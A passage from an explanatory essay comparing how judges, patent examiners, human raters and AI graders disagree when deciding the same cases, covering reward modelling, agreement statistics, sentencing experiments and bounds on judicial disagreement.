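# When judges, patent examiners and AI graders decide the same case differently

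## Why compare judges and patent examiners with the graders of AI answers?

Courts, patent offices and AI companies all depend on people who apply a general standard to one case after another. A judge sentences a defendant under a statute. A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve protection. A rater at an AI company, or at a firm it hires, reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. Two judges, two examiners or two raters may decide the same case differently, and so may two language models that do the rater's job. Legal scholars and AI researchers both study such disagreements, and in both fields it is often unclear whether either decider has made a mistake.

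Federal courthouses in the United States promise to assign criminal cases to their judges at random, so over enough cases each judge should see roughly the same mix of offences and offenders. *Prison Sentencing Patterns for Drug Offenses in U.S. District Courts* (2023), from the nonpartisan data project TRAC, covered 40 courthouses and found the widest gap between judges in San Diego. Between July 2018 and June 2023, one judge there had a median prison sentence of 13 months for a drug offence, while another had a median of 77.5 months. In Tucson, all five judges' medians fell between 17 and 24 months. Gaps are common, though. When TRAC compared sentences of all kinds at 159 courthouses, half had a difference of 16 months or more between judges' medians.

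A chatbot was asked for some acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other listed some methods. Four raters compared the two answers and disagreed about which was better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give this pair as an example of a split over safety. In a less sensitive example, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and raters differed over how much detail they wanted. If the developer had asked only one rater, the record would show a clear winner for each pair, but the winner would have depended on which rater was asked.

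### How an AI answer gets its label

Developers collect these choices because most people can tell a better answer from a worse one, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and the choice between them, and the records are called preference data. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how a company gets them. The company usually contracts with a data vendor, and the two agree on written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. The company then samples answers from a recent version of the model it is training, because comparisons of another model's answers tend to help less. A rater reads the conversation and marks a point on a scale, such as one from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales allow ties and others don't, but developers normally reduce the mark to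 one chosen answer and one rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one, so both may be wrong.

A few hundred thousand such choices are still far too few to cover everything a model might write, so the developer fits a reward model to them: a second model that reads any prompt and answer and returns a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

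$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until the formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for becoming too different from an earlier version.

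The formula allows for disagreement but cannot represent the reason for it. Suppose three quarters of the recorded choices on some kind of question favour A. The best-fitting lead is then the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points. The lead is the same whether every rater leans weakly towards A and chooses it three times in four, or three quarters of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The reward model therefore ends up with the same number for hesitant raters as for divided ones. That number also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, and the rater's own psychology and culture, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course based on the textbook. Common practice discards even more information. Zhang and colleagues note that when several raters have labelled a pair, developers usually train on the majority vote, so three votes to one and four votes to none become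 the same record in the training data.

Rule-based evaluation replaces the question "which is better?" with written rules, and usually replaces the rater with an AI grader, a language model that compares or scores answers. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. People first write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, a copy of the model criticises each answer using one randomly drawn principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI grader picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly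 person would say. These picks are again preference data, and the rest of the training proceeds much as before.

Rules can be much more specific than that. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI grader that labels answers to legal questions in a set order. It marks whether the answer attempts the question or declines it, whether the supplied passages support the answer, whether the conclusion is right, and whether the answer leaves out an essential condition. If the passages contain what is needed, the first label on which two answers differ decides the winner. Otherwise, declining beats attempting. Choosing the winner from the labels doesn't depend on a rater's taste, though someone had to decide that support from the passages should count before correctness.

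### How far the comparison with courts goes

He and colleagues liken writing the principles to legislation, applying them to adjudication, and updating the model to enforcement. Adjudication is the part that matters here, because judges, examiners, raters and AI graders all apply a standard that somebody else wrote, and that standard often doesn't settle the case. A rule to minimise harm might cover only physical injury, or it might also cover distress and damaged reputations, and an AI grader can switch from one reading to the other even when the text stays the same.

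Principles also conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point that a rule either applies or doesn't, whereas principles have weight and a decider has to balance them. They call the latitude this gives raters and AI graders "alignment discretion", after the discretion of judges. Judges, examiners and raters also often decide alone. One judge usually passes sentence, one examiner usually handles an application, and many preference records hold a single rater's choice, so nobody sees what a colleague would have done.

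Judging and patent examination differ greatly from grading AI answers, and some of the differences make it hard to apply lessons from one to another. A prison sentence can take years from a person's life, while one label among hundreds of thousands barely changes a reward model. But when many labels share a tendency, the trained model repeats it in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues contrast this with precedent, which develops one case at a time and so gives courts a chance to correct it.

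Training also differs. Judges come to the bench after years of legal practice, whereas Anthropic largely let crowdworkers in its early project use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI made agreement with its own researchers one of four criteria for selecting labellers, so some of the agreement in its data came from how it selected them.

A federal judge must also state the reasons for a sentence, an examiner must explain a rejection, and in both cases the losing side can appeal to a higher body. A grader who clicks on answer B gives no explanation, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the choice was considered or careless. Courts have other ways to keep interpretation in check, according to He and colleagues, such as binding precedent, canons of construction and a documentary record of what the legislature was trying to do, but they find little that corresponds to these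 in the training of AI models.

Inconsistent decisions are easier to study in AI grading than in court, because anyone with a modest budget can give the same answer to two graders, or to the same grader again a month later. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same course, estimates that one human preference costs between one dollar and more than ten, and an AI grader's costs under a cent. Franzone and colleagues could therefore have four AI graders label all 2,400 of their answers. No court can have four judges independently try the same defendant, so legal researchers have to rely on experiments with identical case files or on inference from ordinary records.

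The comparison is weakest when graders have hardly any rule to apply. A judge who disregards the statute makes an error even if the sentence is wise, whereas a rater told only to pick the better answer breaks no rule by preferring short ones. Rule-based evaluation is more like a court's work in this respect, because it gives graders written rules that they can misapply.

### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases to which two deciders give the same label. The disagreement rate is 100% minus this share. Raw agreement is easy to compute, but it can look impressive even when the deciders choose at random. Suppose that two graders each pass 90% of answers, choosing independently and at random without reading them. Both pass a given answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so they agree 82% of the time.

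Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed raw agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader passes answers. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. The table shows four invented pairs of graders, with each pair labelling 100 answers.

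| Each grader passes | Both pass | Only the first passes | Only the second passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (independent) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 95 | 91 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

The two middle pairs split on ten answers each, yet one kappa is nearly twice the other. The last pair has the highest raw agreement in the table and a kappa close to zero. At least one grader in that pair failed nine answers, but both failed only one of them. With a 50% pass rate, at least one grader failed 55 answers, and both failed 45 of them. Almost all of the last pair's 92% agreement comes from answers they both passed, so if the goal is to catch bad answers, these two graders are mostly catching different ones.

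The disagreement rate is still a better measure than kappa for some purposes. A defendant wants to know how likely it is that another judge would have decided otherwise, which is the disagreement rate without any correction for chance. Kappa also varies with the pass rate, as the table shows, so comparing kappas from two datasets can mislead when one has many easy cases. When labels lie on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two widely used sets of preference data, well above chance but far from consensus.

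### What a difference between deciders can mean

Neither measure depends on which answer is right. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Joshua Fischman (2014) separates three quantities that are often confused. Inconsistency is how often two judges would decide the same case differently, indeterminacy is how often the law fails to require one particular result, and error is how often a decision conflicts with the result the law does require.

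Disparity is none of these. It is a gap between averages, as when one judge grants 20% of applications and another grants 35% of a comparable set. Disagreement concerns the individual cases underneath. Fischman imagines two judges who both find for the plaintiff half of the time. They show no disparity whatever. They might favour the same plaintiffs in every case, or opposite ones in every case, and the averages would look identical. (Averages do put some limits on the rate of disagreement, which is how researchers get anything out of records in which each case has only one decision.)

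Measuring error requires a correct answer to compare decisions against. Fischman gives the example of a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so they never disagree. Then a third judge joins who decides every case correctly. If each judge hears a third of the cases, the share decided wrongly falls from all of them to two thirds, but the average disagreement rate between pairs of judges rises from zero to two thirds. Someone who looked only at the disagreement rate would conclude that the new judge had made the court worse.

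Value disagreement occurs when deciders know the facts, understand the rule and make no mistakes, but still disagree because they weigh values differently. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. Raters may all accept that a reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing needless anxiety. But whether they prefer a blunt reply that mentions diabetes and brain tumours or a soothing one depends on how they rank those aims. If two raters disagree for this reason, a third would add a vote but wouldn't correct an error, since neither has made one.

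Not every persistent disagreement is a clash of values, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical enough to act on. Those raters are answering different questions, and the remedy is a clearer instruction. Other raters have no settled view and answer only because the task requires it.

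Raters could have disagreed about the question on disciplining a pet in any of these ways. One might have skimmed the second answer. Another might have taken "better" to mean "does what the user asked", and a third might think it wrong to hit an animal or to explain how. The preference data would look the same in each case. Showing the careless rater the pair again would probably reveal the mistake, and a clearer instruction might settle what "better" means, but the rater who objects to hitting animals would most likely give the same label every time.

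## What happens when many judges decide the same case?

Until the 1970s, researchers who studied sentencing had to compare judges who had decided different cases, so they could not be sure whether differences in sentences came from the judges or the cases. In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, avoided this problem by sentencing the same defendants on paper. All 43 active judges took part, along with seven senior judges, who carry a lighter caseload. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports the results.

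Over six weeks, each judge received up to thirty presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the offence and the offender's history for the sentencing judge. Twenty were real reports from the circuit's courts, with names, places and dates changed, and covered familiar federal crimes from bank robbery to illegal gambling. No judge received the file of a defendant he had already sentenced. The researchers sent out 1,465 reports and got 1,442 responses, so the judges did roughly half a year's normal sentencing on top of their real work.

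In Case 1, the defendant was a union official convicted of extortionate lending and tax offences. The median sentence was ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine, but sentences ranged from three years to twenty years with a $65,000 fine. At least twelve judges gave 15 years or more and at least twelve gave eight years or less, so a couple of eccentric judges can't explain the range. Sentences in other cases varied in much the same way.

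| Offence | Sentences compared | Harshest | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending, tax offences (Case 1) | 45 | 20 years, $65,000 | 10 years, $50,000 | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 48 | 18 years, $5,000 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from an interstate shipment | 45 | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Heroin possession | 39 | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year's probation |
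| Transporting stolen securities | 46 | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges were not unanimous on whether to imprison the defendant. Unanimity among forty-odd judges is hard to reach, and in the theft case one judge out of 45 prevented it. But Partridge and Eldridge also set aside the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, and the remaining judges still split over prison in 12 of the 20. They called this "disparity", meaning disagreement about the same case rather than a gap between averages.

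The sentences were hypothetical, so the judges may have taken less care than they would in court, and a few of the sentences were unlawful. To see how much this mattered, Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at eight cases involving offences that nearly every judge would know well, and at the 32 judges with more than five years on the bench. The sentences still varied about as much. The study may also have understated disagreement, because every judge worked from the same report, whereas in practice two probation officers may describe similar offenders differently. Parole, however, would have reduced the effect of these differences. In Case 1 the sentences ranged from three to twenty years, but the earliest possible release dates ranged only from one year to six years and eight months.

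### Few judges were always harsh

The same judge can be harsh in one case and lenient in another, although lawyers often attribute differences in sentencing to some judges being tough and others soft. Partridge and Eldridge ranked 50 judges from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient) in each of thirteen cases, then averaged each judge's ranks. A judge who always ranked in the middle would average 25.5, and 29 judges averaged within three points of that. Yet 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. Judge 33, who averaged 27.0, gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another.

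If ranks had been assigned at random in every case, about 27 of the judges would have averaged within three points of the middle, so most judges' averages are hard to distinguish from chance. The harshest judge is a clear exception, averaging 5.4 and never ranking lower than about eleventh. Partridge and Eldridge counted only two consistently harsh judges and one consistently lenient one, and leaving such judges out would barely have reduced the disagreement.

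They didn't conclude that the other judges were irrational. Each judge could perhaps have explained all thirteen sentences sensibly and consistently, but the explanations would have varied from judge to judge.

Experience didn't make the judges agree more either. Partridge and Eldridge compared the 32 longer-serving judges with 18 who had joined the bench within the previous three years, and the two groups' sentences differed significantly in just one case out of twenty, which is what chance would produce. The test could usually detect only large gaps between the groups, of around 40 percentage points. But the longer-serving judges plainly had no consensus, since they gave at least half of the harshest sentences in all twenty cases and at least half of the most lenient in fourteen.

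One of the circuit's districts, the Eastern District of New York, already used sentencing councils to reduce such differences. Before passing sentence, a judge there had to give two colleagues a chance to discuss the case. All ten of the district's judges in the experiment had at least two years' experience of these councils. Working alone, they gave sentences ranging from 5 to 15 years in both Case 1 and the bank robbery case. Years of discussing sentences had not given them a common approach. Discussing a particular case in a council might still pull its sentence towards the middle, but the experiment did not test that.

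Partridge and Eldridge used the last ten files to look for the cause of the disagreement. Each file came in two versions that differed in one respect, and half of the judges, chosen at random, got each version. In one file, the defendant's earlier arrests had led to probation and a short jail term in one version and to almost nothing in the other. This made a large difference to the sentences. Nine of the 23 judges who saw the worse record gave a harsher sentence than any of the 23 who saw the better one. But the judges in one group disagreed with each other as much as those in the other group did. The judges also disagreed over whether a guilty plea should earn a lighter sentence. When asked about one defendant whom a jury had convicted, 19 would have reduced the sentence for a guilty plea and 24 would not have changed it. Even so, Partridge and Eldridge thought that settling questions like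 these would do little to narrow the range of sentences.

### Splitting the disagreement into parts

The Second Circuit's sentences mixed prison, probation and fines, so the researchers could rank them but could not say how much harsher one was than another. A national survey allowed researchers to measure disagreement in years. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in late 1979, and *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the sentences that 208 of them gave to 16 invented offenders. A card for each case listed seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, record and role, whether the offender had pleaded guilty or gone to trial, the amount of money involved, and either whether a weapon was used or whether the offender belonged to a criminal organisation.

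The results fill a table with 208 rows, one for each judge, and 16 columns, one for each case. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use this table to explain how disagreement divides into parts. The average sentence across the table was 7.0 years, while one judge, whom they call Judge 3, averaged 5.0 years. In Case C, the average across all judges was 3.7 years. If Judge 3 were two years more lenient than average in every case, the judge's sentence in Case C would have been 1.7 years. It was 4 years, which leaves 2.3 years unexplained.

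The two-year gap is Judge 3's severity, which here is below average. The other 2.3 years could have two causes. Judge 3 might have a stable tendency to treat this kind of case harshly, which is a personal pattern, or might have been in an unusually stern mood that afternoon, which is occasion noise. The sentence that judge $j$ gives in case $c$ is therefore

$$x_{jc} = m_c + s_j + p_{jc} + o_{jc}$$

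where $m_c$ is the average sentence for the case, $s_j$ is the judge's severity, $p_{jc}$ is the personal pattern and $o_{jc}$ is whatever belongs to the occasion. If the last three are unrelated to one another, their variances (the averages of their squares) add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pattern}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}$$

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, expresses each spread in years. Standard deviations don't add up directly, because one source of disagreement sometimes reinforces another and sometimes offsets it. *Noise* calls the spread in severity "level noise" and the spread in personal patterns "pattern noise". With this survey, it has to count occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

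According to *Noise*, the total standard deviation for the average case was 3.4 years and the standard deviation of severity was 2.4 years. Squaring these gives variances of about 11.6 and 5.8, so about half of the variance comes from some judges being harsher overall than others. The rest comes from judges being harsh about different things, or on different days.

The original article points to a less even split. Clancy and colleagues attribute 45% of the variance in prison terms to the cases, 21% to judges' overall severity and 34% to the remainder. Standard deviations can also be calculated from their variance table, which measures prison terms in years. The variance of the remainder is about 12, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. The corresponding figure for judges is 116. Since each judge's average is based on 16 sentences, the variance of severity is (116 − 12) / 16,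 or about 6.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 years.

| Standard deviation, in years | Severity | Personal pattern and occasion noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Noise* | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Calculated from Clancy and colleagues | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The two versions match on severity but differ on the rest, possibly because *Noise* gives a figure for "the average case". If that figure is the average of 16 separate standard deviations, it will be lower than a pooled figure whenever judges disagree more on some cases than on others, and subtracting severity from it will then leave too little for personal patterns. If sentences follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges would give the same defendant sentences that differ by 3.8 years on average according to *Noise*, and by about 4.9 years according to the original table.

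Either way, severity accounts for at most half of the disagreement, which roughly matches the Second Circuit results. Severity seems to matter more in the national survey than in the Second Circuit. Southern judges gave longer sentences than others, and the Second Circuit has no Southern judges. Ranks also don't show how large a gap is, so a judge who adds five years to every long sentence may look no more extreme than one who adds a few months to every short one.

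### What the personal patterns were about

Some of the remaining 34% was clearly not random. The judges differed most in how harshly they treated robbery relative to fraud, which accounted for 11.7 of the 34 points. Differences over the offender's record accounted for another 4.8. If the 34% had been pure chance, each of these features would have accounted for only about 2.3 points. The amount of money, the offender's age and role, and the guilty plea each accounted for no more than that, so the survey gives little evidence of stable disagreement about them. A passing mood does not explain why a judge is consistently tough on robbers and easy on fraudsters over 16 cases, although the survey shows this consistency only within a ninety-minute interview.

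After sentencing, Clancy and colleagues also asked each judge to name the main purpose of the sentence in four of the cases. The most common answer, given about a third of the time, was deterring other people. The other answers were deterring the offender, keeping the offender off the streets, rehabilitation and retribution. More than half of the judges named the same purpose in only four of the 16 cases. In about half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest prison terms, and judges who wanted rehabilitation often gave the shortest.

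This looks like disagreement about values, since all the judges had the same seven facts and no law specified which purpose to put first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the judges named their purposes only after choosing the sentences, and some may have picked a purpose to fit. Clancy and colleagues also used a generous test that accepted differences with up to a one-in-five probability of arising by chance. Their other findings also suggest a disagreement about values. Among 116 judges who answered further questions, attitudes to punishment, political ideology and region together accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison terms, although an analysis with so many variables and so few judges tends to overstate the connection. Career history and other background facts added little.

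Judges also disagreed about how severe a given punishment was. Two judges might consider a fraud equally serious but choose different sentences because only one of them thinks six months in prison is worse than two years of supervision. This disagreement would show up in the figures as severity or as a personal pattern, even though the judges agreed about the crime.

The arithmetic does not distinguish a mistaken judge from one with unusual principles. *Noise* treats the average sentence in each case as if it were just and calls any distance from it an error, but it acknowledges that the average judge may be wrong, in which case an "error" might correct an injustice. As Fischman's imaginary court showed, a judge can disagree with every colleague and be the only one who is right.

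### A six-and-a-half-hour test

Seven facts on a card give a judge little on which to base a prison sentence, and critics of such experiments say that busy judges may not take them seriously. More detail might bring judges closer together, but *Noise* predicts that it would give them more to disagree about. A more recent experiment, reported by Uhl and Pickett in *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025), used an examination that candidate judges in Poland had to take anyway. The 232 candidates studied all received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a judgment, choose a sentence and justify it at length. Their careers depended on the result.

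The candidates still disagreed widely. According to the Institute of Criminology at Cambridge, where Andrzej Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore have chosen different types of punishment about 60% of the time. Prison terms also ranged from a few months to several years, and some fines were many times larger than others. For the same theft, some candidates would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine equal to the price of about six Big Macs, while others would have given the thief four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

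Uhl and Pickett's study answers the complaints that judges in experiments see too little information and have no reason to read it carefully. It also addresses a problem with surveys that mix new judges with veterans, or judges from different regions, because part of the spread in their decisions may reflect those known differences. Uhl and Pickett's candidates were all at the start of their careers and took the same exam in the same legal system.

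The candidates might have decided differently in a real court, where they might have been more cautious or learned what their colleagues usually do. They were writing for examiners, who may reward a well-argued judgment whatever sentence it reaches. The Second Circuit's experienced judges disagreed as much as its new ones, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation for the candidates' disagreement, but American judges in 1974 are only indirect evidence about Polish candidates. The examination also gives a lot of evidence about one case but does not show how typical that case is. The case may have been on the boundary between several types of punishment.

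With only one case, researchers also cannot separate the sources of disagreement. A candidate who chose prison might be harsh in general, might be harsh only about theft, or might have chosen a suspended sentence on another day.

### The same judge on another day

Unlike the Polish exam, the 1981 survey can be used to estimate each judge's severity, because 16 cases per judge are enough to do so. But each judge saw each case only once, so the data can't separate a judge's personal pattern from occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues illustrate the problem with three invented judges who sentence the same case at three different times.

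| Years in prison | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second time | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Third time | 2 | 5 | 2 |

A researcher who ran only the second survey would think Judge Z was the harshest of the three, while one who ran only the third would find Z tied for the most lenient. Over all three surveys, Z's sentences average four years and Z is simply inconsistent, while Judge Y has a settled view.

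In principle, having the same judge decide the same case twice isolates occasion noise. The judge's severity and personal pattern are the same both times, so they cancel out when one sentence is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is twice the variance of occasion noise. This is hard to arrange because the judge must not recognise the case. A judge who remembers an earlier sentence will probably repeat it to save effort and stay consistent.

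In other professions, it is easier to test whether people judge the same case the same way twice. *Noise* reports that judges at a large American wine competition, who unknowingly tasted the same wines twice, gave identical scores to only 18% of them. Fingerprint examiners sometimes reached a different conclusion about prints they had already examined, and software consultants gave markedly different estimates for the same job. In court, researchers usually have to look for the influence of something that should not affect the decision. According to the studies that *Noise* cites, sentences tend to be harsher in hot weather, and American asylum judges are 19% less likely to grant a claim if they granted the previous two.

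The most famous finding, which *Noise* also cites, is seriously disputed. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. Many people concluded that hungry judges are more likely to refuse parole. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to go last before a break. The original researchers replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for this. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that scheduling could produce part of the fall, since favourable rulings take longer and judges may avoid starting a long case just before lunch. The recorded fall may therefore be due largely to which cases come last, so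 it would be unwise to use it to measure how much a judge's mood or appetite matters.

Occasion noise is the easiest part of disagreement to call an error. A judge might defend a harsh record, or particular harshness towards robbers, as a considered view of what punishment is for, but no view of punishment makes the outside temperature relevant. Occasion noise also seems to be the smaller part. In every field where *Noise* found a measurement, people disagreed with themselves less than with one another. At one courthouse in Miami, one judge granted 88% of asylum claims and another 5%. If two recent grants made the generous judge 19% less likely to grant the next claim, the chance would fall from 88% to about 71%. An applicant would still have a far better chance there than with the other judge, even on a day when that judge was more lenient than usual.

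## What can be learned when each case is decided only once?

The Miami judges who granted 88% and 5% of asylum claims never ruled on the same claim. When only one judge or rater decides each case, the records show how often each one reaches a given decision, but not how often two of them would disagree about the same case. Their rates still put bounds on how often they could disagree, as long as both had comparable cases.

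Random assignment makes the judges' caseloads comparable, as it does for criminal cases in the federal courthouses. If a clerk draws lots to divide 2,000 asylum claims between two judges, the two groups of claims will be similar, even in ways nobody recorded. If a judge grants 20% of one group, that judge would probably have granted about 20% of the other. Without random assignment, a low grant rate might only mean that the judge got weaker claims.

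Random assignment covers only part of a court system. Immigration courts assign most cases at random, but only among the judges of one court, so a New York case doesn't go to a Miami judge. A judge who retired in 2010 also could not have received a case from 2012, and a court may give all its cases about unaccompanied children to one judge. The US patent office first sorts applications by technology, and *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains that assignment is close to random only within each group of specialist examiners. A fair comparison therefore includes only deciders who could all have received the case.

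Comparisons between judges can also become skewed after cases are randomly assigned. Fischman found that asylum seekers in New York were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim if their judge rarely granted asylum. Excluding those claims makes the strict judges look more lenient than they are, and the remaining claims are no longer comparable across judges. Chance adds a smaller distortion. If two identical judges each decide 100 claims and would grant 40% in the long run, their recorded grant rates will still differ by five or six percentage points on average.

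### The least and the most that two judges can disagree

Suppose that judge A would grant a share $p$ of all the cases, that judge B would grant a share $q$, and that both would grant a share $x$. Then A alone would grant $p - x$ and B alone would grant $q - x$, so the share of cases on which they disagree is

$$d = p + q - 2x$$

The records give $p$ and $q$ but not $x$, because no case went to both judges. But $x$ has limits. It can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates, since the judges can't both grant more cases than the stricter one grants. It also can't be below zero, and if the two rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. Two judges who each grant 80% of cases, for example, must both grant at least 60%. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of $x$ into the formula gives Fischman's bounds:

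$$|p - q| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

Fischman tests these bounds on two US Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases, so their actual rate of disagreement can be observed. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. Those two rates alone imply that they could have disagreed on anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases.

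| | Thomas liberal | Thomas conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg liberal | 25% | 37% |
| Ginsburg conservative | 4% | 34% |

They disagreed on 41% of cases (37% + 4%). That is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one, but nobody could have worked out the figure from the rates.

We learn least from two judges' grant rates when both are 50%. Fischman's two judges, for example, might agree on every case or on none. But two judges who each grant 3% of cases can disagree on at most 6%.

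With more than two judges, the average disagreement between pairs has a lower maximum. If judges A and B decide every case differently, a third judge must agree with one of them each time, because there are only two possible answers. Fischman imagines seven judges who grant between 10% and 60% of cases. Their average disagreement is lowest, at 21%, if they all rank the cases in the same order and differ only in how many they grant. It is highest, at 50.5%, if they spread their grants so evenly that two or three of the seven would grant each case.

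Fischman then applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. The judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%, with no cluster in the middle. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims. Grant rates alone don't show where in that range the true figure lies, but even at the lower end, more than a quarter of the outcomes depended on which judge heard the claim.

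### Is a strict judge strict in every case?

The share of cases on which two judges disagree equals the gap between their rates if the stricter judge is at least as strict in every case, a condition called monotonicity. It would hold if judges differed only in severity, with no personal patterns or occasion noise. Sentencing experiments give good reason to doubt it, because most of the Second Circuit's judges were among the harshest in one case and among the most lenient in another.

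Monotonicity also depends on how researchers sort the outcomes. Some judges who rarely side with employees in ordinary discrimination cases might be the most sympathetic to a white employee who claims reverse discrimination. Fischman suggests grouping a win for that employee with employee losses in ordinary cases, which would bring the judges closer to monotonicity. Judges also need not be very strange to reach the upper bound. If the parties settle all the clear cases before trial, judges may agree on which disputes are generally strong or weak but rank the close ones that reach them differently.

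Monotonicity also matters to economists, who use the random assignment of judges to measure how decisions affect people. Suppose that a strict judge imprisons 60% of defendants and a lenient judge imprisons 40%, and that the strict judge's defendants later reoffend at a rate two percentage points higher. If the extra 20% who went to prison account for that difference, prison raised their chance of reoffending by 2/20, or ten points. But the strict judge might imprison 25% whom the lenient judge would free, and free 5% whom the lenient judge would imprison. The method then subtracts the effect on the smaller group instead of adding it. The estimate is still correct if prison affects both groups equally. But if prison's true effect is ten points for the larger group and twenty for the smaller one, the method gives 7.5 points.

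Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, checked the assumption in courts where several judges vote on the same case. In 35% of divided cases at the São Paulo appeal court, 42% at the US Supreme Court and 49% at a Brazilian superior court, at least one judge was more lenient than a colleague who is usually more lenient. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?*, a summary of the research in Sigstad's own words, puts the share at up to half of divided cases, across more than 2,900 cases in five settings.

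For example, the São Paulo judges Coelho and Castro decided 59 cases together, and their rates of voting for the prosecution differed by about 10 points. Coelho was stricter in 14% of the cases and Castro in 3%, so they disagreed on 17%. The gap between their rates is only a lower bound on disagreement, and treating it as the disagreement rate would miss two fifths of the disagreements.

Yet these results are fairly reassuring for studies that rely on monotonicity. Such studies can tolerate some exceptions as long as the judges who vote for the prosecution in a given case are stricter on average than those who don't. That weaker condition failed in only 11% of divided cases in São Paulo and 4% at the Supreme Court. The strictest judge overall voted more leniently than the most lenient one in 4.3% and 1.1% of cases, respectively. Sigstad calculates that if a decision had an effect of 30 points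 in ordinary cases and 60 points in the exceptions, a comparison of the strictest and most lenient judges would be wrong by about two points in São Paulo and less than half a point at the Supreme Court.

Records with one decision per case would not have revealed any of these exceptions. Sigstad deleted the labels that linked votes on the same case and ran the standard tests for monotonicity, and none gave valid grounds for rejecting it. The most common test checks whether judges who are strict about drug crimes are also strict about other crimes. They generally are, but the order could still reverse in many individual cases. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs*, an experiment registered in 2026, takes a more direct approach by giving invented cases to Polish prosecutors.

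### Second decisions

In some courts, a second judge looks at some of the cases, which shows part of the overlap. In Canadian refugee appeals, one judge decides whether an appeal may go ahead, and another decides the appeals that go ahead. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) used the second decision to check the first.

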